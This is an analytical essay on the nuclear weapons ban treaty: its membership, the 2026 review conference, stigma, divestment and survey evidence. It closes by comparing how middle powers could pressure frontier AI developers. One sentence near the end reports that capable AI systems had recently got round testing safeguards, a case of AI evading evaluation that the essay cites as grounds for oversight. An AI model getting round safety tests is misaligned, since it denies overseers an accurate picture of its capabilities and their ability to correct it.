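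Whether the treaty needed the clause can't be tested, but the ratification record suggests that it helped. Even with the clause, the treaty took more than three years to collect fifty ratifications, most of them from Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific. Losing a dozen of those governments would have delayed it considerably. But the clause made the treaty less credible elsewhere. Sweden and Switzerland both voted for the text but later declined to sign, giving the weak inspection rules as one of several reasons. Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

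### Membership and the first review conference

The treaty had one more signatory when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 than Kawasaki had counted in September. allAfrica quotes the General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that the 75 parties and 26 signatories together make up a majority of the world's countries. They do, but the signatories have promised only not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the full obligations apply only to the 75 parties. Far fewer states have joined than the 122 that voted for the text, which suggests that voting for a ban is easier than joining one. Austria, Ireland and Malta are parties, but no NATO member is.

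Japan did not even send an observer to the conference, the news agency Jiji Press reported. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, the conference's president, said he hoped Japan would eventually see the need to join.

The members spent the week on matters they could settle among themselves. They reviewed the Vienna Action Plan, a list of fifty tasks they had adopted in 2022, and discussed the trust fund, verification and the future role of their scientific advisers. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* lists wider membership as a common demand and says participants described the ban as complementing the NPT. Vietnam's speaker, Do Hung Viet, had presided over the failed NPT conference six months earlier.

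On 3 December Mabhongo described the political declaration that the members expected to adopt the next day. Bích Hồng reports in *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro* that it would reaffirm the treaty's focus on humanitarian consequences and cover aid to victims of testing, a larger role for scientists, and nuclear risks connected with AI. Because no nuclear power was in the room, the members did not have to weaken their language on disarmament as the NPT's parties had in the spring, but nobody present could agree to remove a warhead.

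### How delegitimisation is supposed to work

Most supporters never expected the nuclear powers to sign soon. They think a ban works indirectly, through a chain of effects on other people whose cooperation the nuclear powers need. Each step depends on conditions the treaty cannot guarantee.

| Link | What supporters expect | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A treaty makes nuclear weapons unlawful for its members | Enough states join for the rule to look like a general standard |
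| Stigma | People come to see possession as shameful | The public in nuclear-armed and umbrella states hears of the ban and gives it some moral weight |
| Pressure on allies and banks | Host governments and investors withdraw support | They fear voters or customers more than they fear losing protection or profit |
| Political cost | Keeping the arsenal becomes harder to justify | The nuclear power cannot easily replace the lost support, and the cost exceeds the security it sees in the weapons |

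The second link can build on existing opposition to using nuclear weapons. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", a shared feeling that using one would be monstrous. Supporters of the ban want to extend that feeling to possession. But many people who would be horrified by a nuclear attack also believe that their country's arsenal prevents one. For them, the taboo on use is a reason to keep the arsenal, and it will not become a taboo on possession unless they stop believing that deterrence works. This is why supporters put so much effort into evidence about accidents and false alarms.

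The third link could give a non-nuclear state leverage in the ordinary sense, because allies and banks have something to withhold. How much this matters depends on whether the nuclear power has an alternative. If a missile maker owes $10 billion and enough banks refuse to lend to it that its interest rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point, it pays an extra $10 million a year, which it can probably pass on to the government that buys the missiles. The refusal would hurt only if nearly all the large lenders joined in. An ally that hosts bombs is harder to replace, especially if several hosts act together.

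Opponents object that voters, shareholders and campaigners can embarrass the governments of Britain or Germany but have far less influence in Russia, China or North Korea. Pressure that worked only in democracies might weaken one side's deterrent and leave the other's intact, which NATO governments say would make war more likely. Supporters reply that every nuclear-armed government cares to some degree about its reputation, and that China and Russia compete for the goodwill of the African, Asian and Latin American states that belong to the treaty. That gives those states some influence in Beijing and Moscow, though they would have to be willing to use it to press for disarmament.

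The chain could also have an effect if it stopped partway. A host government might send back foreign bombs, or a bank might stop financing a missile maker, without any nuclear power giving up its arsenal. Those smaller changes are the ones that could plausibly appear within a few years of a treaty's entry into force.

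## What the ban treaty has changed

The ban treaty has been in force since January 2021. Its supporters expected smaller changes on the way to disarmament, and some appeared early. Several American allies attended the members' meetings as observers, a few large pension funds sold their shares in nuclear-weapon makers, and governments condemned nuclear threats in firmer language. Much of this weakened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and there is no good evidence that any nuclear-armed state has changed its forces because of the treaty.

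### How the nuclear powers fought it

The five nuclear-weapon states campaigned against the treaty rather than ignoring it. In a joint statement in October 2018, they said that they would not sign it, that it set no new norm, and that countries thinking of joining should "reflect seriously" on how it would affect international security. China's position had hardened since 2016, when it abstained in the UN vote on the treaty talks.

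American officials also pressed governments one at a time. Swedish newspapers reported in 2017 that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned Sweden by letter that signing the treaty could damage military cooperation. In 2022 Australia abstained on the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty instead of voting against it, as it had before. The American embassy in Canberra responded that the treaty would not allow for extended deterrence, the practice of protecting allies with American nuclear weapons. In their October 2020 letter asking members to withdraw, American officials called joining a "strategic error" and said the other nuclear-weapon states and NATO also opposed the treaty.

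The letter failed, and the treaty's membership has since grown from 50 to 75 states. Sweden never signed, but a Swedish government inquiry had also advised against signing, so it is hard to say how much Mattis's warning influenced the decision.

The Philippines joined the treaty in February 2021 despite being an American ally. Two years later it agreed to open four more bases to American forces, and Washington does not seem to have penalised it for joining. The United States needs Philippine runways and ports but has no plans to keep nuclear weapons there. American officials apparently object to membership mainly where it would interfere with nuclear cooperation, so it is more important to watch whether umbrella states join.

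The political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen has pointed out that a state facing stigma can accept the label, reject it, or turn it back on its accusers. The nuclear powers have mostly done the last of these, accusing the treaty's supporters of endangering the NPT and ignoring real threats. *The potential stigmatizing effect* (Sauer and Reveraert 2018) examined the treaty as a source of stigma a year after its adoption. That stigma still seems largely potential, since a government ashamed of its arsenal would probably be more defensive about it than these have been.

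### Doctrine, deployments and spending

The best evidence of changed language is a G20 declaration from November 2022, after Russia had spent months hinting that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Five months earlier, the ban treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". Campaigners think that statement helped lead to the G20's.

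The ban treaty may have helped bring about the G20's declaration against nuclear threats, but alarm over Ukraine is enough to explain it. China's president, Xi Jinping, had opposed such threats at a meeting with the German chancellor less than two weeks before the G20 met. The declaration was also not binding. Russia announced in 2023 that it was moving nuclear weapons to Belarus, and in November 2024 it widened the circumstances in which it might use them.

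China's language is easy to misread in the same way. *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review* (Evans, 2026), a press release from ICAN's Australian branch, reports that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that a nuclear war can never be fought. Xi said there that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", and a campaigner replied that the ban he wants already exists. China used almost the same words after its first nuclear test in 1964, so the treaty cannot be the source of Xi's wording. The three leaders made no commitment to reduce their arsenals.

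Nuclear deployments in Europe have run counter to the treaty's aims. By early 2025 the United States had replaced its older bombs there with a newer model, the B61-12. Dutch F-35 fighters took over the country's nuclear role in 2024, and Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy the same aircraft to join NATO's nuclear mission. Britain had raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile in March 2021, less than two months after the treaty entered into force. France is adding warheads and will cooperate more closely with some other European countries on nuclear deterrence, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference*.

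The nine nuclear-armed states are also spending more on their arsenals. ICAN, which has reason to look for signs of the treaty's success, estimates that they spent about $73 billion in 2019 and just over $100 billion in 2024, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. According to Africanews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters at the treaty's 2026 review conference that nuclear weapons were "increasingly prominent" in security doctrines.

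Nobody has identified a government that cancelled a weapon or changed a policy because of the treaty. The treaty may still have had an effect, since arsenals might have grown faster without it.

### The allies that sent observers

A state that has not joined the treaty can attend its meetings as an observer. It may speak but not vote, and it takes on no obligations. This gave umbrella states an easy way to show interest, and several used it.

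| | Vienna, June 2022 | New York, late 2023 | New York, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Attended | Attended | Attended |
| Belgium | Attended | Attended | Absent |
| Germany | Attended | Attended | Absent |
| Norway | Attended | Attended | Absent |
| Netherlands | Attended | Absent | Absent |
| Japan | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Germany and Norway attended the first meeting because of coalition politics at home. New governments in both countries had promised in late 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, that they would attend. By the time the meeting opened, Germany had announced that it would buy F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs kept on its soil. Its delegate told the members that joining the treaty would conflict with Germany's NATO membership. The German government evidently saw no contradiction between keeping its nuclear role and taking part in the discussion.

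Russia's war gradually made even attendance harder to defend. Germany stayed away again in 2026, although ICAN and 37 other groups had asked the foreign minister to send someone. Its foreign office told the newspaper nd that the treaty conflicted with German security interests and NATO obligations, and that the Russian threat showed nuclear deterrence to be indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*. The treaty already conflicted with NATO obligations in 2022, when Germany attended, so the war and the new government in Berlin must explain the change.

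Japan has never attended a members' meeting. Before the March 2025 meeting, the government said it had seriously considered going as an observer. Survivors of the atomic bombings strongly criticized its absence, as APLN's *Hibakusha's Call* recounts. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that Japan would skip the review conference too. Since 1967 Japan has followed three principles, under which it will not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is considering an emergency exception to the third. If the treaty were making nuclear weapons less respectable among allies, Japan would be the ally least likely to consider such an exception.

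Australia is the exception to the trend. It has observed every meeting, and in 2026 it sent the deputy speaker of its lower house, Sharon Claydon, who according to Kawasaki is the most senior person ever to represent it there. The governing Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign and ratify the treaty. Anthony Albanese, now prime minister, sponsored the promise, and the party repeated it in July 2026. Labor has been in office for more than four years and has not signed. Signing would be harder if Australia became a base for American submarines able to carry nuclear weapons, and Evans points out that Claydon's own district, Newcastle, is a possible future site. Still, campaigners in Australia can press a sitting prime minister to keep this promise, which they can't do in any other umbrella state.

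### What parliaments managed to change

Parliaments have sometimes pushed governments further than they wanted to go, but only on whether to attend talks on the treaty. Dutch members of parliament pressed their government to attend the 2017 negotiations, and passed a motion before it went to Vienna in 2022. In February 2018, Norway's parliament asked the government to study what joining would involve. The government replied that November that membership was incompatible with Norway's place in NATO, and the large parties accepted this.

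Belgium came closest to breaking with NATO's nuclear policy. In January 2020 its lower house rejected, by 74 votes to 66, a resolution calling on Belgium to remove American nuclear weapons and join the treaty. It would have passed if five members had switched their votes. The resolution would have put a host state's parliament on record against the weapons, though it would not have bound the government.

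A government can decline to join the ban treaty even after its parliament votes in favor. Switzerland has no nuclear ally, and both chambers of its parliament backed joining in 2018. The government asked for time to study the question and in 2024 again decided not to join.

### Two survey experiments

Supporters of the treaty hope that public opinion will move governments that diplomacy cannot. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, three American political scientists, used similar online experiments in the United States and Japan to test whether official criticism weakens public support for the treaty. Some participants were asked only whether their country should join, while others first read one of four messages against the treaty.

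Three of the messages gave arguments that the government really makes: a security argument that the country needs nuclear weapons for protection, an institutional argument that the treaty has weak enforcement and verification, and a normative argument that the treaty might undermine the NPT. In the fourth, participants read that people like themselves opposed the treaty.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports the American results, from a sample of 1,219. *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023) re-ran the analysis on the original data, found no errors that affected the conclusions, and added a comparison of women and men. Without any message, roughly 65 per cent of the sample wanted the United States to join the treaty, including 72.3 per cent of women and 57.9 per cent of men.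 The table shows the change in support after each message, in percentage points.

| Message | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak institution | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| Security | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |
| Harm to the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |

Either of the two strongest arguments alone reduced support from a clear majority to slightly less than half. The argument about the NPT, which diplomats use constantly, had the smallest effect. With a standard error of 4.4 points, its overall effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Men became 2.9 points more favourable after reading it, which Daarstad and colleagues treat as meaningful, but a rise that small could easily be due to chance.

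The messages all had little effect on participants' opposition to nuclear weapons themselves. Americans who turned against the treaty apparently decided it was a poor or risky way to get rid of the weapons. Herzog and colleagues add that Americans may favour eventual elimination without a majority supporting disarmament now.

The Japanese experiment had very different results. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. In the group that read no criticism, 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent did not, and 7.3 per cent were undecided. After each of the four messages, support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent. The fictitious claim that 74 per cent of similar people opposed the treaty had no detectable effect either.

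Each Japanese group had about 260 people, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about seven points. The researchers could have missed a small effect, but they would have seen a drop of 17 or 19 points. The two countries probably differed because many Americans were forming an opinion on the spot, while the Japanese had been hearing about nuclear weapons all their lives.

The 75 per cent may be a little high, because the survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when newspapers and television cover the subject heavily. A poll that year by NHK, the public broadcaster, put support at 65.9 per cent. Japan's security situation has also worsened since then. USALI's *Japan's Nuclear Arms Dilemma*, which introduces an interview with an adviser to Japan's NPT delegation, says that three nuclear-armed neighbours have made security the top priority,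 while American behaviour has cast doubt on the promise to defend Japan.

Baron and colleagues concluded that Japanese leaders "cannot hide from the TPNW" (the ban treaty) and suggested that a future government might send a delegation to the members' first meeting. Japanese governments since then have done very little about the treaty and have not visibly suffered politically for it. The Liberal Democratic Party has led all of them, and 72 per cent of its supporters in the survey wanted Japan to join. People can favour a treaty without basing their vote on it, especially when jobs and prices are also election issues.

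A government can therefore respond to the treaty's popularity by talking the public out of supporting it or by staying out of the treaty despite that support. American officials could probably talk much of their public out of it, at least for a while, though the experiment measured opinions immediately after a one-sided message, and in a real debate campaigners would answer back. Japanese officials cannot change their public's mind, but so far they have not needed to. Other survey experiments, however, find that large shares of Western publics would approve of nuclear retaliation, even though many of the same people want abolition.

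### Banks and pension funds

*Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a series of reports by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX, tracks who finances the companies that help make nuclear weapons. The February 2025 edition counted 260 financial institutions with substantial stakes in, or loans to, 24 such companies, down from 287 a year earlier and 338 in 2021. Campaigners attribute the decline to the stigma against these weapons.

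The amount of money supports them less well. Over the last of those years, the value of the shares and bonds rose from $477 billion to $514 billion, though new loans and underwriting fell. The value rose even though there were fewer investors, partly because arms companies' share prices were climbing. The reports also leave out holdings below a minimum size, so an investor can drop off the list without changing its policy.

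Some investment decisions do look connected to the treaty. In January 2018, six months after the treaty was adopted, ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants and teachers, announced that it would sell its investments in tobacco and nuclear weapons, together worth about €3.3 billion. It had previously accepted nuclear-weapon makers because the NPT allows some states to have the weapons, and it attributed the change to shifts in society and abroad. The largest exclusion, by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, did not result from the treaty, since the fund began excluding companies over nuclear weapons in 2006. In early 2024 PAX and ICAN listed 109 institutions that limited investments in nuclear-weapon makers in some way, many of them with exceptions.

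Even a sincere exclusion does not necessarily cost a weapon maker money, because when a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them and the company's cash balance does not change.

European finance became more favourable to arms makers after 2022. Governments wanted more weapons and asked investors to help pay for them, and the shares that ethical funds had given up became very profitable. The share price of BAE Systems, which builds Britain's nuclear submarines, more than tripled between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, the fund manager owned by the German insurer, said that some of its sustainable funds could again hold arms makers, including companies that do nuclear-weapon work for the states the NPT recognises. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the sovereign wealth fund while a commission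 reviewed the rules. The dispute behind that decision was mainly about companies operating in Israel, but the review also covers weapons. The figures in the 2025 edition of *Don't Bank on the Bomb* stop in August 2024, too early to reflect most of these changes.

Guidance that the European Commission issued in June 2025 to encourage defence investment helps explain why the stigma did not hold. It said that EU sustainable-finance rules should exclude only prohibited weapons, meaning those banned by treaties that most member states have joined. That covers landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons, because only three of the 27 members belong to the ban treaty. The treaty's supporters had hoped that investors would put pressure on reluctant governments, but under the guidance those governments' reluctance to join keeps nuclear weapons off the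 list of exclusions.

### Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster-munition treaties

The ban's supporters modelled their strategy on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and both have now lost members. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which cannot lawfully leave the landmine treaty during a war, declared that it was suspending it, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

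Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw from the landmine ban treaty, and Latvia's voted 66 to 14. Finland had complied for years at some expense, destroying about a million mines. Its politicians now argued that Russia, which never joined the treaty, was laying mines all over Ukraine, and that Finland had a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia to defend.

This is evidence against the theory of delegitimisation. These were democracies with free newspapers and active charities, where stigma is supposed to work best, and they gave up the norm within months once they thought mines would help them survive. A nuclear power values its arsenal far more than Finland valued its mines.

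The withdrawals from the landmine treaty can also be read more favourably. The governments that left all border Russia or Belarus, and more than 160 states remain. Those that left also went through parliament, gave the required notice and explained their decisions at length, which suggests they still took the rule seriously. But this is a limited defence, because a norm is needed mostly when states are tempted to break it.

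No state has left the ban treaty, but this is a weak comparison because members have had to change very little so far. None had nuclear weapons to give up when it joined, or an ally's nuclear weapons to remove from its territory.

### The argument over whether the treaty is worth having

Critics say the treaty puts pressure on democracies but not on autocracies, and the record largely supports them. Parliaments debated the treaty in Brussels, Oslo and The Hague, and the funds that sold shares were Dutch and Scandinavian. Nothing comparable happened in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang. Supporters had expected the treaty's members in Africa, Asia and Latin America to have some influence in Moscow and Beijing. Those states had a chance to use it in June 2022, four months into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They condemned all nuclear threats but did not name Russia, which was making them, and several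 Western observers complained about the omission. The general wording kept the members together, but it also spared Moscow most of the embarrassment.

The ban treaty puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies, but that pressure has had little effect. No country hosting American nuclear weapons has sent any back in response, so the imbalance has not yet weakened anyone's deterrent. Critics cannot consistently claim both that the treaty achieves nothing and that it is disarming the West.

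There is limited evidence for the common claim that the ban treaty weakens the NPT. Three NPT review conferences in a row have failed, but because of disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran. At the 2022 conference, the nuclear powers accepted a sentence in the draft that acknowledged the ban treaty's existence. No member has cited the ban treaty as a reason to leave the NPT or turn away inspectors. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, says that whether the two treaties are compatible depends on how their supporters handle the disagreement, and warns about polarisation.

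At the 2026 NPT conference, NATO's representative, Ambassador Ruge, made a subtler version of the objection, arguing that extended deterrence has helped prevent proliferation (NATO, 2026). If so, a campaign that persuaded American allies to give up U.S. protection might lead one of them to build its own bomb. South Korea is the obvious worry, since many South Koreans already want one. The argument is reasonable, but the doubts about American protection now spreading in Europe and Asia come from Washington's own conduct, not from the ban.

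The defenders' main reply is that norms take decades. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not agree to destroy their stocks until 1993. This may well be right, but on its own it is a weak argument, because it would excuse any result for the next sixty years. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working*, an article from late 2023, makes a bolder claim in its title. It also lists evidence against that claim, including Russia's hints about nuclear use in Ukraine, its withdrawal from the test-ban treaty, and an Israeli minister's suggestion of dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza.

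Defenders also say that nuclear powers would not fight a meaningless treaty so hard. This argument has some merit, and the American warnings to Sweden and Australia are better evidence for it than any joint statement, because American officials were reacting to small steps by particular allies. But writing a letter takes little effort, and the United States seems to have punished nobody for joining. When New Zealand closed its ports in 1985, the United States suspended its security commitment to the country, which shows how it acts when it considers a nuclear dispute with an ally very serious.

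Both sides could say now what would change their minds, such as whether Germany, Norway and Belgium return as observers once the war in Ukraine ends and tensions ease. If they do, the war had only interrupted their interest. If they stay away, their 2022 visits probably owed more to a brief moment in coalition politics than to a growing norm.

Australia is a stronger test because its government has promised to join. If it signed and kept its American alliance, it would show that an umbrella state can do both, and other allies would have to explain why they cannot. Critics could fairly call the treaty symbolic if Australia's work with American submarines and bombers did not change after it signed. But if Washington had to alter its plans, non-nuclear states would have their first clear case of the treaty affecting a deployment.

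Investment funds offer a way to test the treaty's effect without waiting for another government to sign. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand belong to the treaty, while Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway do not, and all six are rich democracies with large investors. If funds in the first group keep excluding nuclear weapons companies while funds in the second stop, treaty membership probably has some effect. If both groups buy the shares back at about the same rate, returns and fear of Russia are the better explanation. A researcher would have to allow for NATO membership, which might produce the same difference on its own, since all three countries in the second group are in NATO and none in the first is.

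## How AI differs from nuclear weapons as an object of pressure

Non-nuclear states got the most from nuclear powers when they controlled something specific, such as their own restraint, a missile base or a harbour. States that build no frontier AI have less restraint to offer, but developers depend on them for customers, data-centre sites and some of the machinery that makes AI chips. These states also deal mainly with private companies, and the head of at least one says that AI development should slow down.

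### Few states have restraint to sell

A latent state could bargain with its restraint because it could build a bomb and the nuclear powers feared that it would. Hardly any state could do the same with frontier AI today. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power (a country with some global influence, but far less than a superpower) can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. Companies in France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates train large models, but they trail the leaders.

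A state that caught up in AI would still struggle to win concessions in exchange for restraint. In the bargaining example for the 1968 treaty, *b* was what a state gained if others abstained too, *s* was what it lost by abstaining, and *V* was the harm the nuclear powers expected if it built weapons. The values below are again only illustrative.

| | *b* | *s* | Lowest price (*s* − *b*) | *V* | Result |
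|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with no AI industry | 1 | 0 | None needed | 0 | Nobody would pay for its promise |
| Middle power with a strong AI company | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | No deal |
| The same state, about to release a model that helps attackers anywhere | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | A deal at any price from 5 to 8 |

The middle power's *b* is low because American and Chinese systems would still expose it to most of the risk. Its *s* is high because it would be giving up an industry. *V* is low because a French model as good as last year's American one takes some customers from American companies but does not let France destroy a city. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms how other states treat its owner, whereas AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance.

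The third row shows how a state's restraint could become valuable, but few states are likely to be in that position. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is large, developer states might offer a lot for a rival's restraint, but almost no other state could build such a system. If it is small, many states could build one, so rewarding any single state for abstaining would achieve little. Non-developer states therefore clearly have less leverage from offering to abstain from AI than from offering to abstain from nuclear weapons.

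Developer states want other countries to take their side. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* describes two rival groups: the American-led Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals and cheap electricity, joined both within about three weeks in the summer of 2026. It also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving the chip designer Nvidia. The US State Department has since warned that members of Pax Silica cannot be trusted partners if they take a substantial part in a competing project.

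Kazakhstan's position resembles that of a non-aligned state courted by both sides in the Cold War. So far, the rewards have been chips, investment and a say in setting standards, none of which makes frontier AI safer. A government that wanted to use this competition to make AI safer would have to ask for that, and perhaps accept a smaller data centre. It would also lack an advantage that non-nuclear states had in 1968, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the same treaty and both needed other states to sign it.

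### Chips, data centres and customers

Nuclear arsenals depended very little on other countries. The first American bombs used uranium from the Belgian Congo, but by 1968 the United States had more than it needed, and no arsenal had foreign customers. Frontier AI has foreign suppliers and foreign buyers, which gives non-developer states more to withhold.

Of AI's inputs, chips have the most concentrated supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Winter-Levy argues that such chokepoints are useful to middle powers in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens them most. Horowitz and Kahn think the advantage is temporary. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and export controls give the countries they target a reason to develop substitutes. The United States would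 have the same reason if the Netherlands ever applied its controls to American companies. A cut-off would also take effect slowly, since chips already in data centres would keep working.

The larger obstacle is political. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, the Netherlands and Japan are American allies, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The states with the best chokepoints are therefore reluctant to risk American protection, as the umbrella states are.

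They also depend on American models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing its newest model, but later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy expects harsher ones if progress accelerates. A government that threatens to refuse an American model has to consider that Washington may withhold it first.

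Data centres are more like the bases and harbours where non-nuclear states got some of their best results, because a government can refuse a site without anyone else's agreement. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that Australia plans to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of grid connections. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, presented the rules as a way to attract investors. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government also wants companies to train models in Australia because this would give it more "access and influence".

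Hosting data centres to gain leverage is the opposite of New Zealand's approach in the 1980s, when it closed its harbours to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. It has some logic, since a government can inspect a data centre on its own soil and, in an extreme case, cut off its power. But ministers who have promised voters jobs and investment will hesitate to threaten this, and most developers can build elsewhere. Public opposition to data centres in the United States makes foreign sites more valuable, which should strengthen Australia's position somewhat.

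#### A worked case: the EU market

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, evaluate the models and fine the developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it.

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $60 billion a year, a fifth of them in the EU. If the EU excluded it, it would lose $12 billion a year. If other large markets joined in, and together with the EU they accounted for 45 per cent of its sales, it would lose $27 billion a year. These figures are invented and are for sales, not profit.

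| Demand | Yearly cost of complying | EU alone ($12 billion at stake) | Larger group ($27 billion at stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | $1 billion | Complies | Complies |
| Long delays to every release worldwide | $15 billion | Leaves the market | Complies |
| No larger models | $40 billion | Leaves the market | Leaves the market |

The EU can get modest safety measures alone and could get more with partners, but no plausible group of customers could make a developer give up its main business. Two earlier disputes fit this pattern. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about a month later with an age check and clearer privacy information. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

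Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr recommend the larger group. Under their proposal, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Each government would benefit if the others held firm, but its own companies would lose a useful tool if the developer withdrew, and Washington might retaliate. A similar difficulty arose at the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent.

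Governments can sometimes overcome this. When President Donald Trump threatened to invade Greenland and impose tariffs on countries that stood in his way, European leaders prepared trade counter-measures and he settled for a security pact. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* also credits a fierce reaction in financial markets, and finds more cases in which middle powers gave way. It is also easier to unite behind defending a neighbour's territory than behind a testing standard. Even so, markets are the clearest advantage that non-developer states have over the non-nuclear states of 1968.

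### A target that is hard to define

Other states find it harder to specify what they want an AI developer to give up than what they want a nuclear power to give up. A warhead is a physical object with one purpose, and inspectors can count it if its owner lets them in, whereas AI is software with thousands of uses that private companies build for sale.

Promises about AI are also harder to check than promises about nuclear weapons. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared five sets of international arrangements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to those on nuclear energy and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such powers, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying that convention because it might reveal companies'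 proprietary information. AI developers would have at least as strong an objection, since inspectors often most need to see the information that competitors would most like to steal.

Chips are the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one author's view that inspection would be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware and prepared their methods early. It also cites the main reservations, that chips emit no radiation to detect and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. By counting chips, inspectors would learn how much computing power a country has, but little about whether a particular model is dangerous.

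AI is also harder to delegitimise. Campaigners could condemn the possession of nuclear weapons because ordinary people had no use for them, but many voters use AI at work and would not accept that having it is shameful. A campaign would need a narrower target, such as releasing a model without independent tests or letting an experimental agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) act freely on the internet.

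Commercial ownership of AI gives outside governments some leverage, because companies want customers, permits and investors in many countries, and courts can fine them. Non-nuclear states could not use these pressures against the governments that owned the bomb. Commercial ownership makes a general treaty harder to write, but it gives individual governments more ways to punish specific conduct.

### Developers who ask for a slower pace

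Nuclear powers wanted their weapons because they believed in deterrence, but some of the scientists who first understood the bomb were much less comfortable with it. Hatz recalls that Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and that Niels Bohr appealed to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt for international control. Governments owned the project and could ignore these scientists, whereas some of the experts worried about AI run the companies developing it.

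In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to that agency as a model. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned that AI development could have severe consequences if it does not slow down, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

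Some governments responded quickly. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which noted that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards. Støre said AI companies' concerns had prompted the call. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and South Africa. They asked for mandatory tests, shared reporting of serious incidents and work towards an international institution.

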